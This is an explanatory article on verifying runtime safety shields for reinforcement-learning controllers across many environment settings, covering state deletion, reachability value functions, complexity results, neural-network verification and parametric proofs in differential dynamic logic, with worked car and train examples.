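# Verifying safety shields when there are too many settings to check

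## What is a safety shield, and what does verifying it for every setting mean?

A safety shield is a runtime component that lets a controller's action pass if it is safe and otherwise replaces it. Control engineers often call it a safety filter. The controller may be a neural network, a planner or old code that nobody has verified. The shield has a much narrower job, so its designers can prove things about it that they couldn't prove about the controller. Any such proof depends on assumptions about the world, such as the road's friction, the obstacles' positions or the rules in force. When these change, the proof no longer applies, and there are usually far too many combinations to redo it for each one.

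### Where the shield acts

Much of the research on shields comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many episodes it adjusts its policy, the rule that maps states to actions, to collect more reward. The usual model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$ and, for each state $s$ and action $a$, a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for each next state $s'$.

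Nothing in this loop prevents harm. The agent has to try actions to find out what they do, and a penalty for crashing takes effect only after a crash. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that penalties don't guarantee safety later either, because an agent that has stopped exploring and does what has worked best so far may still choose an unsafe action.

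Shields began as a way to correct ordinary reactive systems, meaning hardware and software that respond continuously to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to learning agents and described two places to put the shield. A pre-shield ("preemptive" in the paper) limits the agent to safe actions before it chooses. A post-shield ("post-posed") checks the agent's choice and replaces an unsafe action with a safe one.

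Pre-shields need a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, which several common ones do. Post-shields work with any agent, including one with a finished policy that was never designed for a shield. But when a post-shield replaces an agent's proposed action during training, it is unclear which of the two actions earned the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues considered punishing the rejected action or crediting it with the reward the replacement earned. Under both schemes, the shield has to stay on after training because the final policy may still propose unsafe actions.

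The tests were small. In one, a simulated car learned to drive around a block without hitting the walls. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing when the simulation ended. Computing the shield took two seconds.

### Computing a shield for one known setting

A shield must forbid actions that make a later failure unavoidable, as well as those that cause one immediately. A drone flying too fast towards a wall has not collided yet, but no action can prevent the collision. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, use this case to distinguish states that merely satisfy the constraints from safe states, from which the system can still avoid failure forever. The shield has to keep the system within the set of safe states, which is smaller.

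For a finite model the computation is a process of deletion. Let $F$ be the set of failure states and start with everything else, $W_0 = S \setminus F$. Then delete every state from which no action is sure to stay inside:

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{for some } a,\ \text{every possible next state lies in } W_k \,\}$$

A next state is "possible" here if its probability is above zero, however small. Deleting a state can leave other states without a safe action, so the step repeats until a round deletes nothing. The remaining states form the set $W^*$. In each of these states, the shield allows exactly the actions whose possible next states all lie in $W^*$. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with a delivery drone on a grid, where a southwest wind can push the drone diagonally. In the cell next to a building, the drone may hit the building whether it heads north or east, so the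 first round deletes that cell. Two more rounds delete cells further back, from which the wind could force a crash in two or three moves. The running time grows linearly with the size of the model, but the model can be enormous.

A shield can intervene surprisingly early. Alshiekh and colleagues built one for a water tank that must stay below 100 litres and whose valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the valve from opening above 93 litres. This is correct because, if the valve opened at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at the maximum of 2 litres per second, with no outflow, would bring the level to 100.

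Positions and speeds are continuous, so the safe set can't be found by deleting states from a list. Suppose a car must stop before a barrier, and its brakes slow it by $b$ metres per second every second. At speed $v$, it needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) that is 100 m if $b$ is 2 and 50 m if $b$ is 4. The largest safe set therefore contains every combination of speed $v$ and distance to the barrier $d$ with $d \geq v^2/2b$, and the shield only needs to brake fully when the next action would take the car out of this set. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a car with $b = 5$, starting 8 m from the barrier at 6 m/s under a controller that never brakes. The shield lets the car coast until 3.6 m remain and then brakes at full force.

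The general tool behind this is the safety value function, which measures how far a state is from the point where failure can no longer be avoided. It starts from a margin $g(s)$ that is negative exactly in the failure states, for example the distance to the barrier. It then works backwards in time from $V_H = g$:

$$V_k(s) = \min\big\{\, g(s),\ \max_a \min_w V_{k+1}(f(s,a,w)) \,\big\}$$

Here $f$ gives the next state and $w$ is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, within stated bounds. The formula gives the lowest margin the system will ever reach if the controller always takes the best action and the disturbance is always the worst one allowed. Once the values stop changing, the safe set is wherever $V \geq 0$, and the shield allows an action if $V$ is still at least zero in the next state under every allowed disturbance. If $g$ is just +1 for acceptable states and −1 for failures, this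 reduces to the deletion procedure. For the car, $V = d - v^2/2b$, the gap left after the hardest possible stop. At 80 m and 20 m/s, $V$ is +30 m with the stronger brakes, so the state is safe, but −20 m with the weaker ones, so the car cannot stop in time.

A shield that acts only at the edge of the safe set brakes late and hard. Many designs instead use a control barrier function, which is also positive inside a safe set, and limit how fast its value can fall. With the formula that Hess and colleagues use, such a filter would start to slow their car at 6.6 m instead of 3.6 m.

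Designers often can't compute the largest safe set. Hsu and colleagues estimate that the recursion can be solved on a grid for up to about six continuous state variables. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues note in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022) that, for continuous systems in general, no algorithm can always find the shield that blocks least. Designers then use a smaller safe set, which still keeps the system safe as long as the system can stay inside it.

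### Three properties to verify

The first requirement is soundness, which means that the shield never approves an action that is unsafe under its stated assumptions, whatever the controller proposes. Alshiekh and colleagues build these assumptions into how they compute the shield. They count any run in which the environment departs from the model as a success for the shield, because the shield has to work only in environments that fit the model.

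A shield must also never be left without a safe action. The deletion procedure guarantees this, since a state survives only if some action keeps the system among the surviving states. Shields that come from approximations need a separate check, because a shield could correctly reject every dangerous action and still let the system reach a state where it has to reject every action. Hsu and colleagues ensure that a safe action remains by using a fallback policy, such as full braking. Their shield approves an action only if the fallback could still keep the system safe afterwards, so the fallback remains available at every later step even if the shield never uses it. Practical tools still need to handle states with no acceptable action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a library in which a pre-shield offers the least risky actions in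 such a state, although the original safety threshold no longer holds there.

Without permissiveness, the other two properties would be trivial to satisfy. For example, a robot that never moves is perfectly safe. A permissive shield blocks few safe actions, and a perfect one blocks none. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that learns the best policy behind a perfect shield performs as well in the long run as the best safe policy could. A sound shield therefore reduces long-run performance only by blocking safe actions. This holds for shields that rule out harm altogether. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that soundness and full permissiveness can conflict when a shield may allow a small probability of harm.

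### Settings, and the full claim

A setting is everything about the environment or the task that stays fixed while the shield runs but can differ between deployments, such as the strength of the brakes on today's road. We write θ for a single setting and Θ for the setting space, the set of all settings in which the shield may have to work. A gust of wind that changes from second to second is a disturbance, which the recursion above already covers.

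Some settings are physical parameters, such as mass, friction, braking strength and wear. They change how the system moves, and therefore the probabilities in the MDP. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses a model of this kind, in which a hidden parameter governs the transitions during each episode. According to *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), most shields assume that the dynamics are known, which is seldom true in practice.

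Other settings concern the layout or the safety rules. Changing them, for example by moving the barrier or adding a rule, changes the failure set $F$ but not the physics. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the robot must not crash, and it must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. Without the bomb rule, the correct shield would be different.

The remaining kind is what a perception system reports. The physics and the rules may be exactly right while the shield receives the wrong state. Individual errors vary from moment to moment, so the setting is how the sensor errs, for instance how far off its readings can be. If the car's range sensor can read up to 5 m too long, a shield that needs 50 m has to brake at a reading of 55 m. *Physical AI* (2026) lists fresh state estimates with justified error bounds among the things a filter needs besides a correct calculation.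 Without such a bound, little can be proved. Könighofer and colleagues (2025) observe that a shield can guarantee that the system never enters a state marked "collision", but can't guarantee that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

A mismatch in either direction causes problems. Suppose the shield assumes $b = 4$ but the road allows only 2. At 20 m/s, the shield lets the car get within 50 m of the barrier before braking as hard as it can, and the car hits the barrier at about 14 m/s, even though every step of the shield's proof was correct. If the shield instead assumes 2 and the road allows 4, the car stops safely, but the shield starts braking at 100 m when 50 m would have been enough, so it is less permissive than it could be.

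The full claim that one would like to verify is this:

> For every θ in Θ and every controller, the shielded system stays safe.

The guarantee holds only if the system starts in a state that is safe for its setting. No shield can help a car that begins 80 m from the barrier at 20 m/s with $b = 2$. Covering every controller adds little difficulty, because the shield checks each action without regard to where it came from, so Hsu and colleagues can prove their theorem for all controllers at once. Covering every θ is harder because the safe set changes with the setting. Θ is close to what engineers call the operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is meant to work safely. Hess and colleagues say that practical use still requires showing that one formal guarantee can cover whole classes of similar scenarios, "including parametrized variations".

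The claim also doesn't specify whether the shield receives θ as an input. A shield that does can brake at 50 m on one road and 100 m on another. Without θ, it can allow only actions that are safe in every setting that could be the true one, and for some setting spaces no such action exists. For example, an obstacle might block either the left lane or the right lane, too close for the car to brake in time. Swerving into the open lane is safe, but if the shield can't tell which lane is blocked, it has no action that is safe in both settings.

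Since the full claim is hard to establish, most methods prove something weaker. It can give way in several places:

- Harm may have a small permitted probability, often over a limited number of steps, instead of being ruled out.
- The claim may cover most settings instead of all. The gap is then the violation risk, the probability that a randomly drawn setting is one in which the stated safety level is not met. A bound on this risk that comes from a random sample holds only with a chosen confidence, and is known as a PAC (probably approximately correct) guarantee.
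- Θ may shrink to the part that a verifier has managed to clear.
- The claim may begin only once the shield has worked out, from what it observes, which setting it is in.
- It may hold for a simplified or learned model, with no proof that the model matches the world.
- It may hold for one particular controller, in which case retraining the controller voids it.

"The car stops in time on 99% of roads" is easy to confuse with "on every road, the car stops in time with probability 99%" because the numbers look alike. The first claim allows for a road on which the car crashes every time. The second rules that road out, but still allows one crash in a hundred approaches on every road.

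## Why not check every setting one by one?

The most direct way to establish the full claim is to compute a shield for every setting. This is feasible for a small model with a few parameters. But each additional parameter, rule or state variable multiplies the work, so a few small additions can turn hours of computing into centuries.

### How the work multiplies

A grid with $k$ cells per dimension has $k^n$ states if the system has $n$ state variables. If a setting consists of $p$ parameters and the designer tries $m$ values of each, there are $m^p$ settings. A list of $r$ optional safety rules, any of which may be in force, gives $2^r$ rule sets. To cover every combination, the designer has to compute values for

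$$k^n \cdot m^p \cdot 2^r$$

grid cells.

*Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly, 2026) describes a fast solver that lets us roughly estimate how long checking every setting would take. On one workstation graphics card, it solves a pursuit problem with four state variables 61 times a second, each time computing which states lie outside the safe set.

Suppose a delivery robot's model takes just as long per setting and has six parameters: braking strength, grip, load, slope, wind and sensor error. Ten values of each make a million settings, and the card would check these in about four and a half hours. Adding ten optional rules, each switched on or off, multiplies the time by 1,024, to 194 days. With twenty rules it would take 545 years. A thousand cards would cut that to six and a half months, but ten more rules would push it back above 545 years.

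More detailed models make each computation slower. According to *A Novel Unified Framework for Solving Reachability, Viability and Invariance Problems* (2021), the time for the standard grid method grows as $n N^{n+1}$, where $n$ is the number of state variables and $N$ is the number of grid points per dimension. The grid has $N^n$ points, each point needs derivatives in $n$ directions, and the number of time steps grows in proportion to $N$. With 50 points per dimension, going from four state variables to six multiplies the work by 3,750. One computation then takes about a minute, and checking the million settings takes almost two years without any optional rules. The memory for one computation rises from 50 megabytes to 125 gigabytes.

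Computing all the settings at once doesn't help by itself. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) treats the parameters as extra state variables, called "virtual states". On a grid, the robot's four state variables and six parameters would make a ten-dimensional problem with the same number of cells as before, so the paper uses newer methods for high-dimensional problems.

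Checking is easier because each setting stays fixed while the shield runs. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) analyses systems that can switch between discrete modes during a run. The computation its algorithm needs grows with the square of the number of modes, because it checks switches from each mode to every other. If the robot could switch between its million settings in this way, the algorithm would have to check about a trillion pairs.

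### Settings that change the size of the model

Varying the braking strength, load or slope changes numbers in the model but leaves its states and actions the same, so one can at least write down a grid of settings and start checking them.

Each pedestrian has a position and a velocity, which adds four state variables if they move in a plane. With 50 points per dimension, every additional pedestrian multiplies the number of states by 6.25 million. A shield computed for one pedestrian can't be used for two, because it has no entries for the second one's position and velocity. If there is a known maximum, the designer can build the model for that number and mark the missing pedestrians as absent, but then checking an empty street takes as much computation as checking a full one. Without a maximum, there are infinitely many settings to check.

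Walls and parked cars don't move, so they change only the failure set and add no state variables. A designer can therefore treat each possible obstacle as an optional rule. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) does this for a robot that discovers obstacles as it drives. The number of subsets of rules grows exponentially with the number of rules, so the method prepares one shield per rule, rather than one per subset, and combines them at runtime. A floor of 10 by 10 squares, any of which may be blocked, has $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) possible layouts but only 100 rules.

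### One policy for several settings

The estimates so far assume that the shield receives θ and can look up the right entry. If it doesn't receive θ, the same fallback has to work in every setting. A shield that permits a small probability of harm then needs a policy that keeps this probability within the limit in every setting, and finding one can be hard even for two settings.

Raskin and Sankur (2014) proved in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* that it is NP-hard to decide whether a single policy can meet given probability limits in two fully known environments. A fast general method for this problem would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems, including many that people have tried for decades to solve quickly without success.

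The proof turns a number puzzle into a safety problem. Suppose the puzzle is to split the numbers 2, 3 and 6 into two groups with the same product. The corresponding MDP has one step for each number $v$, and at each step the policy picks action $a$ or $b$. In the first environment, $a$ leads one step closer to failure with probability $1/v$ and otherwise ends the run safely, while $b$ always leads one step closer. In the second environment, the two actions swap roles. For any fixed choice of actions, the failure probabilities in the two environments multiply to 1/36, so both can be at most 1/6 only if each is exactly 1/6. The policy achieves this by choosing $a$ for the 6 and $b$ for the 2 and the 3, which also solves the puzzle, since 2 × 3 = 6. Choosing actions at random doesn't avoid the need to solve the puzzle. With three numbers there are only eight combinations to try, but with 50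 there are about $10^{15}$.

The result holds both for memoryless policies, which look only at the current state, and for policies that remember the whole run. The limits in the proof are the same for both environments, so finding the memoryless policy with the best worst-case probability is also NP-hard. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) cites the result in this form.

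With two environments, the problem is hard because some probability of harm is permitted. If the policy must avoid failure with certainty, Raskin and Sankur's methods take only polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. But when the number of environments can grow, the problem is hard even if certainty is required. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) studies policies that must reach a goal with certainty in every environment on a list. Deciding whether a memoryless one exists is NP-complete, which means NP-hard but with solutions that are quick to check. If the policy may use memory, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which is believed to be harder still. It remains PSPACE-hard even in models without loops, where reaching the goal just means avoiding dead ends.

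Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, study a case between these two. The problem is to find the highest expected reward a policy can guarantee across several environments over a limited number of steps, which covers failure probabilities if failure gives a reward of −1. For policies that use only the current state and the time, they prove that this is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which puts it somewhere between NP and PSPACE.

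These results don't show that a shield that knows θ is hard to compute. The designer can compute one by solving an ordinary MDP for each setting, which takes polynomial time per MDP, but there are a great many settings. The results are also worst-case, so a particular pair of road conditions may be easy.

### Checking a neural network

If the shield or the controller is a neural network, the designer can make θ one of its inputs. To verify safety in every setting, the designer then has to determine whether any input in the allowed range produces a forbidden output. This single question replaces the separate checks for each setting, but it is hard to answer.

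The usual networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver for such networks and claimed that the problem is NP-complete. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) found flaws in the proof, repaired them, and showed that a single layer is enough to make the problem hard.

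Once we fix which units are active, the whole network is linear, and linear programming answers the question quickly. But a network with $h$ units has $2^h$ possible combinations of active and inactive units. The ACAS Xu networks, a standard test case from aircraft collision avoidance, have 300 units each, which gives about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations. Practical solvers can handle some networks of this size because they eliminate most combinations without trying them.

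Adding settings as inputs brings back the exponential growth. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) consider a simple method that checks every region of the input space in which the network is linear. For a network with $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $n$ units, the number of regions grows as $n^d$. With 50 units, going from four inputs to ten raises the number from about 6 million to about $10^{17}$. They prove that no method can do essentially better in the worst case, assuming that certain logic puzzles take exponential time, as most researchers believe.

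A yes-or-no answer is also of limited use for shielding, because one unsafe input is enough for a "no". Every agent that Corsi, Amir and colleagues checked in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) failed verification, despite having no collisions in 100 trials. A designer would rather know how much of the input space is unsafe, and where. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), Marzari, Corsi and colleagues proved that counting the unsafe inputs, once rounded to a fixed number of digits, is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) notes that listing the whole safe area is at least as hard, since anyone with the full list could use it to work out the count.

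Exact counting is slow even for small networks. Marzari and colleagues tried it on networks with two hidden layers of 32 units. The count took between three and four hours with two inputs, and with five inputs it was still unfinished when they stopped it after 24 hours.

### When the worst setting is enough

If one setting is at least as dangerous as all the others, it is the only one we need to check, even if there are a million. For the car approaching a barrier, this is the setting with the weakest brakes.

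To see exactly when this works, call a state "better" than another if the car is no faster and no closer to the barrier. Let θ* be the setting with the weakest brakes and $W^*$ its safe set. A shield built for θ* is sound in every setting if two conditions hold:

- For every state, action and disturbance, the next state under θ is at least as good as the next state under θ*.
- Any state that is better than a state in $W^*$ also lies in $W^*$.

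The shield approves an action only if it would keep the car in $W^*$ with the weakest brakes. With stronger brakes, the same action leads to a state that is at least as good, so the car is still in $W^*$, and the same argument applies at the next step. It also applies to several parameters at once. If weaker brakes, a heavier load and a steeper descent each make the next state worse, the designer only has to check the weakest brakes, heaviest load and steepest descent together. The drawback is that the car always brakes as if it were in this worst case, even when conditions are better.

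Many parameters have no single worst value. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of a drone whose flight depends on the wind's strength and direction. A west wind is dangerous if there is a building to the east, and an east wind is dangerous if the building is to the west. Even the car's brakes have no single worst value if a lorry is following closely, because the car can then also crash by stopping too quickly.

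In other cases there is a worst setting, but checking it doesn't help. More obstacles can only shrink the robot's safe set, so the worst floor plan has every square blocked, and no shield can keep the robot safe there.

### Danger between the extremes

When neither end of a range is always worse, checking both ends can still miss a crash. Suppose a car will reach a crossing in 4 seconds, and a pedestrian starts 6 m before the car's lane, which is 2 m wide. The setting is the pedestrian's constant walking speed $v$, which ranges from 1 to 3 m/s. At 1 m/s, the pedestrian has walked 4 m when the car arrives and has not reached the lane. At 3 m/s, the pedestrian has walked 12 m and has already left the lane. But at 1.75 m/s, the pedestrian has walked 7 m and is in the middle of the lane.

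If we treat the car and the pedestrian as points, the safety margin in metres is

$$g(v) = |4v - 7| - 1$$

which is 2 at the slow end, 4 at the fast end and −1 in between. Checking the extremes is enough if the margin never dips below the straight line between its two end values, for each parameter with the others held fixed. The lowest margin is then at one of the corners of the setting space, of which six parameters have 64. The pedestrian's margin does dip below that line.

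A grid of settings can miss the crash as well. The dangerous speeds lie between 1.5 and 2 m/s, so checks at 0.6, 1.4, 2.2 and 3 m/s would find nothing wrong. If the car were 12 seconds away and the pedestrian 18 m from the lane, the dangerous range would be only 0.17 m/s wide. A finer grid takes much longer to check when there are many parameters. For the delivery robot, halving the spacing in all six would multiply the number of settings by about 64 and increase the checking time from four and a half hours to 12 days.

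However fine the grid is, it also proves nothing about the settings between its points without a further argument. One such argument uses a limit on how fast the margin can change. Here the margin changes by at most 4 m for each 1 m/s of walking speed, so the 2 m margin at 1 m/s rules out a collision from 1 to 1.5 m/s, and the 4 m margin at 3 m/s rules one out from 2 to 3 m/s. That leaves only the speeds between 1.5 and 2 m/s, which are exactly the dangerous ones.

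## Can one proof cover all settings?

Algebra can cover the settings that lie between the points of a grid. A car travelling at speed $v$ with braking deceleration $b$ needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop. The derivation assumes only that $b$ is positive, so it doesn't have to be repeated for $b = 2$ and $b = 4$. A safety proof can treat a whole shielded system in the same way, using symbols in place of numbers, so that it holds for every value the symbols can take.

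### A train with symbols for brakes

Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a logic for programs that control continuous motion. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use it to build shields. Their simplest example is a train that must stop before a point $e$ on the track. The train is at position $x$ with speed $v$, and at least once every $T$ seconds its controller chooses between braking at rate $B$ and accelerating at rate $A$. In dL, the controller and the motion look like this:

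$$\text{Ctrl} \equiv (a := -B)\ \cup\ (?\,G\,;\ a := A)$$

$$\text{Plant} \equiv t := 0\,;\ \{x' = v,\ v' = a,\ t' = 1\ \ \&\ \ t \leq T \land v \geq 0\}$$

The sign ∪ offers a choice between two branches. $?\,G$ is a test that closes its branch unless the condition $G$ holds, so the train may always brake but may accelerate only when $G$ is true. In the second line, position changes at rate $v$ and speed at rate $a$, for at most $T$ seconds and without rolling backwards. The safety claim is

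$$\text{Init} \rightarrow [(\text{Ctrl}\,;\text{Plant})^*]\ \ x \leq e$$

The star means that the two programs repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". So a train that starts in a state satisfying Init never passes $e$, however long it runs and whichever permitted actions it takes.

To find $G$, suppose the train accelerates for the full $T$ seconds. It travels $vT + AT^2/2$ and reaches the speed $v + AT$, from which it needs another $(v+AT)^2/2B$ to stop. All of this has to fit before $e$:

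$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \leq e$$

At 20 m/s, with $A = 1$ and $T = 1$, the train covers 20.5 m while it speeds up to 21 m/s. If $B = 2$, it then needs 110.25 m to stop, so it may accelerate only if it has at least 130.75 m left. If $B = 4$, about 75.6 m is enough.

A proof about runs of any length needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, rules out failure and survives every step. Here the invariant is that the train could still stop in time if it braked now:

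$$x + \frac{v^2}{2B} \leq e$$

The invariant $x + v^2/2B \le e$ rules out failure because $v^2/2B$ is never negative. While the train brakes, $x$ grows at rate $v$ and $v^2/2B$ shrinks at the same rate, so their sum stays constant. While the train accelerates, the sum grows, but at most to the left-hand side of the rule for $G$, which the controller has already checked is no more than $e$. Every step therefore preserves the invariant.

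The argument requires only that $A$, $B$ and $T$ be positive, so it covers every combination of positive values. A new parameter adds a symbol to the formulas instead of multiplying the number of cases by ten.

### From the proof to a shield

The controller in the proof describes a set of permitted actions, and any driver that stays within that set is safe, including a neural network. The shield only has to check each proposed action against the set. Braking is always permitted, and acceleration is permitted if $G$ is true in the current state. Otherwise, the shield brakes. KeYmaera X, a program that lets users build dL proofs and checks every step, includes a tool called ModelPlex that extracts such checks from proved controllers. The shield needs numbers for $A$, $B$ and $T$ only when it runs.

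Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, did this for a car on a highway lane with another car ahead or behind. All their parameters are symbols, and the braking force and reaction time may change within bounds during the drive. They also used the extracted check before deployment. A verifier can search for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network picks a forbidden action. If no such state exists, the network can drive without a shield. For two networks trained in a highway simulator, the search found many counterexamples.

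### Bounds that tighten at runtime

Even when $B$ is unknown, a shield need not assume the weakest plausible brakes on every trip. Feng and colleagues write the proof in terms of bounds on the unknown values, which the shield tightens as it gets more information. In one example, the command $u$ produces the actual acceleration $pu + q$, where $p$ and $q$ are fixed but unknown. The shield keeps a lower bound $\underline{p}$ and an upper bound $\bar{q}$. Full braking then slows the train at a rate of at least $\underline{p}B - \bar{q}$, which replaces $B$ in the stopping distance.

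Suppose $B = 4$, $\underline{p} = 0.6$ and $\bar{q} = 0.4$. The guaranteed braking rate is then 2, and the train needs 100 m to stop from 20 m/s. If measurements later show that $p$ is at least 0.95 and $q$ is at most 0.1, the rate rises to 3.7 and the stopping distance falls to 54 m. The bounds are also symbols in the proof, so the shield can update them without a new proof.

The proof must still cover the moment when the bounds are updated. The invariant holds with the old bounds just before the update, but it must hold with the new ones for the next step. Feng and colleagues therefore require a proof that tightening a bound can only make the invariant easier to satisfy. This is clear for the train, since a higher $\underline{p}$ or a lower $\bar{q}$ shortens the stopping distance.

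An invariant based on a best guess would fail this requirement. Suppose the braking rate is between 2 and 4 m/s² and the designer uses the midpoint, 3. A train at 20 m/s with 70 m left then counts as safe, because it seems to need only 67 m to stop. If a measurement lowers the upper bound to 2.5, the midpoint drops to 2.25 and the stopping distance rises to 89 m. Even though the measurement is correct, the proof no longer guarantees that the train can stop in time.

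### A slope that varies along the track

A setting can also be a whole function. In another version of the model, the track has an unknown slope, which adds $f(x)$ to the train's acceleration at position $x$. The designer knows only that $f$ never exceeds some $F$ smaller than $B$ and changes by at most $k$ per metre.

The cautious approach is to assume that the brakes achieve only $B - F$ everywhere. A shield can do better if it has an upper bound $y$ on the slope term at the train's current position. The track may get steeper as the train moves, so in the model the bound increases at the rate $y' = kv$ until the next measurement.

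The invariant then estimates the stopping distance twice. Write $D(b) = v^2/2b$ for the distance needed at braking rate $b$. The train can certainly stop within $D(B-F)$, and over that distance $f$ can't rise above $y + k \cdot D(B-F)$. This gives a better braking rate, and with it a shorter distance:

$$x + D\big(B - \min(F,\ y + k \cdot D(B-F))\big) \leq e$$

One of Feng and colleagues' tests uses $B = 4$, $F = 3$ and $k = 0.0025$. At 20 m/s, the cautious estimate of the stopping distance is 200 m. If $y = 0.5$, the slope term can reach at most 1.0 over those 200 m, so the train decelerates at 3 m/s² or more and can stop within 67 m.

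### Noisy measurements and a failure budget

The shield gets $y$ from sensor readings, which contain noise. A reading $\omega_i$ taken at position $x_i$ equals $f(x_i)$ minus some noise $\eta_i$. It follows that

$$f(x) \leq \omega_i + k|x - x_i| + \eta_i$$

The shield doesn't know $\eta_i$, but its designer knows the distribution. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the shield replaces $\eta_i$ by $\sigma z_\varepsilon$, the value that the noise exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$. It can also average several independent readings with weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1. With probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$,

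$$f(x) \leq \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\omega_i + k|x - x_i|) + \sigma z_\varepsilon \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

With $n$ equal weights, the square root is $1/\sqrt{n}$. If $\sigma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, the margin for a single reading is 5.6 m/s², which is useless to a designer who already knows the slope adds at most 2.5. With 25 readings, the margin is 1.1, but the extra readings come from further back along the track, so their terms $k|x - x_i|$ are larger.

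Each update has a risk $\varepsilon$ of giving a wrong bound, and the chance that at least one bound is wrong is at most the sum of these risks. The shield starts with a safety budget, such as $10^{-6}$, subtracts $\varepsilon$ for each noisy update and skips any update whose risk exceeds the remaining budget. Feng and colleagues prove that the entire run is then safe with probability at least one minus the budget. The randomness in this guarantee comes from the sensor, so the guarantee holds on every track that fits the assumptions. If the shield gets a fresh budget for each episode, the risks add up across episodes. Ten thousand episodes at $10^{-7}$ each allow a total risk of one in a thousand.

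The calculation is valid only if nobody selects the readings by their values. An agent that took twenty readings and kept the most favourable one would get a bound that is wrong with probability far above $\varepsilon$. The shield therefore requires the agent to choose the weights and $\varepsilon$ without seeing the values. It also never reuses a reading in a later control cycle, because the train's state by then depends on earlier readings and could reveal something about them.

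The designer writes the rules for turning readings into bounds in a small language. For each rule, the framework generates a proof obligation, which is a formula the user must prove. The rules leave open how much budget to use and how to weight the readings. A neural network can learn to make these choices, since a bad choice wastes budget but can't break the guarantee.

### Four simulated tasks

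Feng and colleagues tested the framework on four tasks. In each, they compared an agent behind an adaptive shield with one behind a fixed shield, whose bounds never tighten, and one without a shield. All three agents used the same learning algorithm, and the other two also received the inferred bounds as inputs so that they had the same information as the agent with the adaptive shield. The table gives averages over three training runs.

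| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Crashes in training, no shield | Crashes in final test, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
| Train on new tracks, irregular slope, precise sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 102.7 | 0.0 |
| Train on new tracks, smooth slope, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 325.7 | 0.7 |
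| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987.0 | 25.0 |

No shielded agent crashed in any of these runs.

On the single hill, the train starts 1,000 m from a station, moving at 30 m/s, and has to stop in the last 100 m. The gain over the fixed shield depended on the choice of inequality. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the sensor's maximum error of 0.3 m/s², produced the 7.0 in the table. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, produced 5.4, no better than the fixed shield. For 20 readings and a risk of one in a million, Hoeffding's margin is about 0.35 m/s². Chebyshev's is about 39 m/s², far more than the 3 m/s² that the slope can add at most.

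When every episode had a new track, the best way to use the budget depended on the track and the sensor. On irregular tracks with a precise sensor, averaging the readings at every step earned 9.6 and averaging them every 20 steps earned 8.5. On smooth tracks with a noisy sensor, the same two schedules earned 6.4 and 8.7. The learned policy earned 9.1 in both cases, slightly less than the best fixed schedule in the first case and more than both in the second.

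In the river task, the physics is simple, but the safety rule depends on the location of the bridge, which is unknown. The robot gets readings only when it is within 5 m of the bridge and its lamp is on. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. With the fixed shield, the uncertainty always stayed too high for it to cross, and it lost 0.1 points in each of its 50 steps.

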